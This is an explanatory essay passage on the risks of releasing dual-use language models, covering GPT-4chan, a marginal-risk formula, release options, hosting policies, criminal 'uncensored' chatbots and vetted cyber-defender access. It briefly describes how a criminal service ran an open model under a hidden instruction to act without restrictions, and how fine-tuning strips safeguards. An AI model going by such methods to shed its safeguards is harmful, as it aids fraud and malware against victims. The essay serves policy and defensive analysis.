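GPT-4chan also did better when it wrote its own answers. But TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it contains no false claims, so a true but irrelevant reply passes. Another language model graded the answers, and it was probably trained on few written in the style of 4chan.

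Kilcher later said he had wanted to expose a flaw in the test. That would be a useful finding. Other researchers would need access to the model to check it, but registered access would have been enough.

### Measuring marginal risk

Kilcher's question about GPT-J can be put more precisely. The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it:

M = E[H | release] − E[H | no release],

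where H is the total harm and E is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

By this definition, a model can cause harm even if another model could produce the same output. Someone could have generated abuse with GPT-J, but if GPT-4chan made the abuse easier or more common, the difference counts as harm. The lack of a documented victim a few days after release is weak evidence that the model was harmless. The critics' evidence was also incomplete, because examples of vile output show what the model can write but not how much of the same abuse would have occurred without it.

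Suppose that N people are willing to misuse a model and able to run it, and that each would do harm h with it. Without the release, a share s of them would have a substitute that lets them do a fraction q of that harm. Then

M = Nh(1 − sq).

The table applies this formula to a model that helps people commit fraud. All the figures are invented. Each person would cause £10,000 of losses with the model, and a substitute would be 80 per cent as effective.

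| Capable users | Share with a substitute | Harm with release | Harm without release | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | £1.0 million | £0.08 million | £0.92 million |
| 100 | 90% | £1.0 million | £0.72 million | £0.28 million |
| 2,000 | 10% | £20 million | £1.6 million | £18.4 million |
| 2,000 | 90% | £20 million | £14.4 million | £5.6 million |

Better access to substitutes reduces the marginal risk by about 70 per cent, whatever the number of users. But a release to 2,000 capable users, most of whom have substitutes, adds six times as much harm as a release to 100 people who mostly have none. A developer therefore has to consider both how easy the model is to use and what substitutes are available. Vee notes in *Automated Trolling* that anyone with a little technical knowledge could download GPT-4chan and generate more of the same language. Turning off the widget reduced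 the number of capable users a little, and gating would have reduced it much more.

The formula leaves out several things that a real assessment should include. Defenders may use the model to prevent harm, which would lower the marginal risk and could even make it negative. Novices may be less likely than experts to have a substitute, so an easy-to-use release can both raise N and lower s. Rare disasters also matter, since a 1 per cent chance that one user causes £500 million of damage adds £5 million to the expected harm, nearly as much as the whole marginal risk in the last row.

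Repeated releases create another problem, because each released model becomes an available alternative to the next. Ten developers might each truthfully show that their model adds little to what is already public, even though the ten releases together add a lot.

### Comparing the options

The choice of release determines who can check a developer's claims as well as who can misuse the model.

| Form of release | Who can check results | Who is shut out | What the developer can revoke | How it can fail |
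|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | People without the hardware or skill | Nothing that people have already downloaded | Users remove safeguards, and copies outlast the original |
| Gated weights | Approved applicants, who can also examine the model's internal workings | People without a recognised institution, or whose applications fail | Future downloads, and legal permission to use existing copies | An applicant lies, or a recipient leaks the weights |
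| Hosted access | Approved users, but only through the model's output | People the provider rejects, and those who cannot send it their data | All access, at any time | Users evade the filters or steal accounts; the provider changes or withdraws the model |
| Withholding | The developer, and perhaps invited reviewers | Everyone else | All use, since it is internal | Someone steals the weights or repeats the training |

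Releasing open weights is the best option for checking surprising results, as the release of the emergent misalignment materials showed. It is also the only option that a developer cannot reverse. For example, Hugging Face could not recover any downloaded copies of GPT-4chan.

Some gates are much stricter than others. Hugging Face lets developers require users to accept a licence and provide contact details before downloading. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, explain that courts generally treat such explicit acceptance as more binding than terms users never have to click on. But a criminal can still fill in the form. Oakden-Rayner's proposal would have someone read each application, which is safer but slower, and it favours people backed by institutions, as DarkBERT's academic-only access did.

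Many developers also release models under licences that forbid particular uses. Under the OpenRAIL family of licences, a user who breaks the conditions loses the right to use the model. The share of models on Hugging Face with such a licence grew from 0.54 per cent in late September 2022 to 9.81 per cent four months later. Ending a user's licence may allow the developer to sue them, but it does not remove their copy of the model.

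A provider that hosts a model can record what users ask, improve its filters and close an account as soon as it detects abuse. Outside researchers can test the model's answers but may be unable to repeat an experiment after the provider updates the model.

People outside the company may also be able to interrupt access to a hosted model. In June 2026 Anthropic restored some organisations' access to its Mythos cybersecurity model after getting permission from the US government (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). A security team that relies on a hosted model therefore needs a plan for losing access, which it would not need if it ran the weights on its own computers.

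Withholding a model is most effective when other people cannot easily repeat the training. Withholding GPT-4chan would have achieved less, since GPT-J and the 4chan dataset were already public. The approach is more effective for a model that only a few companies can build. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed its forthcoming model Astra after tests found it had reached "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A withheld model could still do harm inside the company, where it may have access to computers and the internet.

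### What hosting sites allow

Hugging Face's first terms of service, from May 2021, barely covered moderation but let the company remove anything that concerned it. Gorwa and Veale describe how the rules developed after GPT-4chan. The August 2022 policy gave clear guidelines for comments and discussions, but left models and datasets to public debate with no stated principles. In June 2023 Hugging Face extended its rules to all content. The new list of restricted content included malware, hate speech and attempts to generate code for damaging computers or gaining unauthorised access to them.

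According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), a May 2026 version of the policy lets Hugging Face moderate material outside the listed categories and calls consent "a core value". It still bans content that attempts to generate malicious code.

Read literally, this policy would exclude a model that writes malware, even one made for defensive research. It would also exclude malware itself, yet Pianese and colleagues put their dataset of malicious PowerShell scripts on Hugging Face. The 2023 list had no exception for research, whereas GitHub explicitly permits exploits and malware that have a research use. A team planning to release a model that writes malware cannot tell from the wording what Hugging Face will accept, and would be wise to ask before uploading.

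Gorwa and Veale suggest that a host could judge a model by its intended use, by known misuse or by what people could potentially do with it:

- Intended use is the easiest to judge because moderators can read the developer's description. But a criminal can describe a malware generator as a research tool.
- Known misuse would have justified removing GPT-4chan, since Kilcher had published a video of the bots. For most models, however, the host never learns what people do with their downloads, or learns only after copies have spread.
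- Potential use would let a host act before anyone is harmed. The difficulty is that most capable language models can write some malicious code, so a strict rule would exclude ordinary models along with specialised ones.

Enforcement is another weakness. Hugging Face has banned sexual content made without consent since 2023, but the watchdog AI Forensics found that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing tools on the site readily undressed a picture of a clothed woman. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited this finding in a July letter to Hugging Face. GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude images of women, in 2019, but Gorwa and Veale still found several on the site in 2023.

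Users can also move a banned model to another host. In 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the image-model sharing site Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai's users organised to save the models and uploaded them elsewhere. Civitai had given uploaders a short period before it removed the files, which was fair to them but also gave others time to copy everything. A host would avoid this problem by gating a model at once and deciding later whether to remove it.

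A restrictive licence can help get re-uploaded copies of a model removed from Hugging Face, whose policy prohibits content that violates a licence. In 2023 the company used this rule to remove a model that imitated Chinese leader Xi Jinping's singing voice, on the grounds that the software used to build it had a licence forbidding political activities. The same rule could support the removal of a leaked malware generator. But enforcing whatever terms a developer chooses can also suppress satire, as the Xi case shows.

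### What criminal chatbots are built on

Criminals have little need for researchers to release a specialised model. In December 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported on leaked source code from a service that sold "hacker AI". Researchers at the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University found that it ran on an open model from the French company Mistral. The model had a hidden instruction to act as an AI without restrictions, and it based its answers on public articles about cybersecurity. The service had advertised automatic network scanning and viruses that change their own code, but neither feature existed, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026).

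More than 4,000 people had registered for this service, but only about 200 had paid. Kommersant gives a price range of $60 to $700 for access to such models, while CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) gives $20 to $50 for ordinary subscriptions. The customers were paying for something they could have downloaded free, which suggests that convenience matters and that many would-be criminals know too little to find or run an open model themselves.

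One leak is not enough to conclude that every such service is a fraud. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found another, Luciferus, sold by subscription on a hacking forum, and judged it capable of generating malware. Sophos' *Devil’s advocate?* explains that "uncensored" means the service lacks the usual restrictions, so a person needs less skill to commit cybercrime.

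Sellers advertise a third service, MessiahGPT, as a tool for producing ransomware, phishing kits and other malware. Ticong (2026) reports in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* that the security company Trellix studied this marketing. Advertisements are good evidence of what criminals want to buy, but they don't reliably show what the product can do. The leaked code is more informative because it let researchers compare the advertised features with the real ones.

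If the leaked service is typical, rules that apply only to models trained on malicious data will miss much of the criminal market. The service's operator needed only a general model with open weights and a written instruction, not a malware collection or crime-forum archive. A hosting site could not have recognised the danger from the model, because thousands of legitimate users download the same file.

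### Vetted access for defenders

The companies with the strongest models have not released their weights. They offer the public a restricted version and approved defenders a less restricted one. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected defenders. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* reports that both are the same underlying model, with key safeguards removed from Mythos 5. Whether a model is general or offensive can therefore depend on its safeguards rather than its training data.

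Anthropic had earlier explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* why it was holding back a general release of its Mythos-class models. It wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of the models' hacking abilities. It added that safeguards must be precise, because the same request can come from an attacker or a defender. Its generally available models still block most cybersecurity work.

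By October, approved security professionals could apply for three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) reports that they accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. The newest model in the programme, Mythos 5.2, is available only to vetted organisations.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the external filters that block security requests. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained further for security work. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and requires them to attest that their work is authorised. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) adds that individual users have needed a hardware security key since 1 September,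 which makes their accounts harder to steal.

OpenAI measured how often each version responded to requests for advanced offensive work, such as combining several flaws into one attack. Sol responded to 1.5 per cent of them with its external filters and 2.0 per cent without, while GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95.0 per cent. The filters therefore accounted for very little of the difference on these requests. Sol itself had learned to refuse, so defenders who wanted this kind of help needed a differently trained model.

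Vetted access has produced useful defensive work. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. It also found more than 400 flaws in the kernel of a popular operating system. An outside customer reported that earlier models had worked on and off for weeks without finishing work that this model completed in under a day.

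The main drawback of vetted access is that a few companies decide who gets the best defensive tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage in security, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. An established firm can prove its purpose more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program, though the volunteer's program may be just as important. Anthropic has tried to reduce this disadvantage by offering $35 million in credits to organisations that help such volunteers, as announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

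Monitoring can also deter legitimate users. A team that must keep its files confidential may find a weaker open model more useful than a stronger hosted one.

A university could run a small gated-access programme for a model that writes malware. It could host the model on an isolated server, give named researchers accounts and record their requests. Those researchers could then check the university's results without receiving the weights. The university would have to pay for the server and for someone to read the records, and it would need a plan for both when the project's funding ended.

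### What a specialised model adds to a general one

Stronger general models tend to reduce the marginal risk of releasing a specialised one, because they are better substitutes for it. By 2026 someone who wanted hateful text could get it from many open models without GPT-4chan. Similarly, the security model RedSage was trained partly on conversations about offensive skills, yet a larger general model with open weights did slightly better on tests of security knowledge. This result gives little reason to think that RedSage's release greatly helped attackers, although the tests do not measure the ability to carry out an attack.

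The right comparison for a specialised model is with models that attackers can already use. The most capable hosted models are poor substitutes for a malware generator if they refuse almost every request for malware. An open model is a better substitute because its users can usually remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. The Positive Technologies and ITMO researchers estimate that open models now achieve results comparable to those of closed systems on cybersecurity tasks, according to Kommersant. If they are right, it is easier to show that a specialised model adds little than it was in 2022.

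GPT-5.6-Cyber and Sol share the same origin, so OpenAI's tests of them help separate a model's willingness to attack from its ability. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model, was far more willing but not consistently more able. It was better at turning known flaws into working exploits, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. Sol did better on a test that also rewarded detailed reports, and on a harder exploit-writing task when each model had 300 turns, though its lead on that task narrowed with 600.

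Removing refusals from an open-weight model takes little effort, so releasing a version that only removes them saves an attacker a modest amount of work. Releasing a model like the PowerShell malware generator would be more serious, because fine-tuning made it more capable. To estimate the marginal risk of releasing such a model in late 2026, though, a team should compare it with the best open model an attacker could run, as well as with the small model it started from.

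General models can also increase the risk from a specialised one. Kilcher relied partly on withholding his bot code, but a current coding model could write much of that code for someone who cannot program. Coding models can help a novice install and run downloaded weights too. This raises the number of capable users in the formula above and may offset some of the benefit of having more substitutes.

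A specialised model also improves when its developer starts from a better base model. A team that repeats an old experiment with a new open model may get a much more capable model from the same malicious data, so it cannot rely on a risk assessment of the earlier version.

Releasing a specialised model brings less benefit once a general model can do the same defensive work, and even a small marginal risk may then be hard to justify. The case for release is strongest when the model does something defenders need that general models do badly, such as running cheaply on a hospital's own computers.

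A model trained on posts from a crime forum may have memorised members' email addresses or details of their victims. A stronger general model that never saw the posts cannot supply this information. A team could therefore have good reason to withhold the weights even if it shows that its model adds nothing to attackers' skills.
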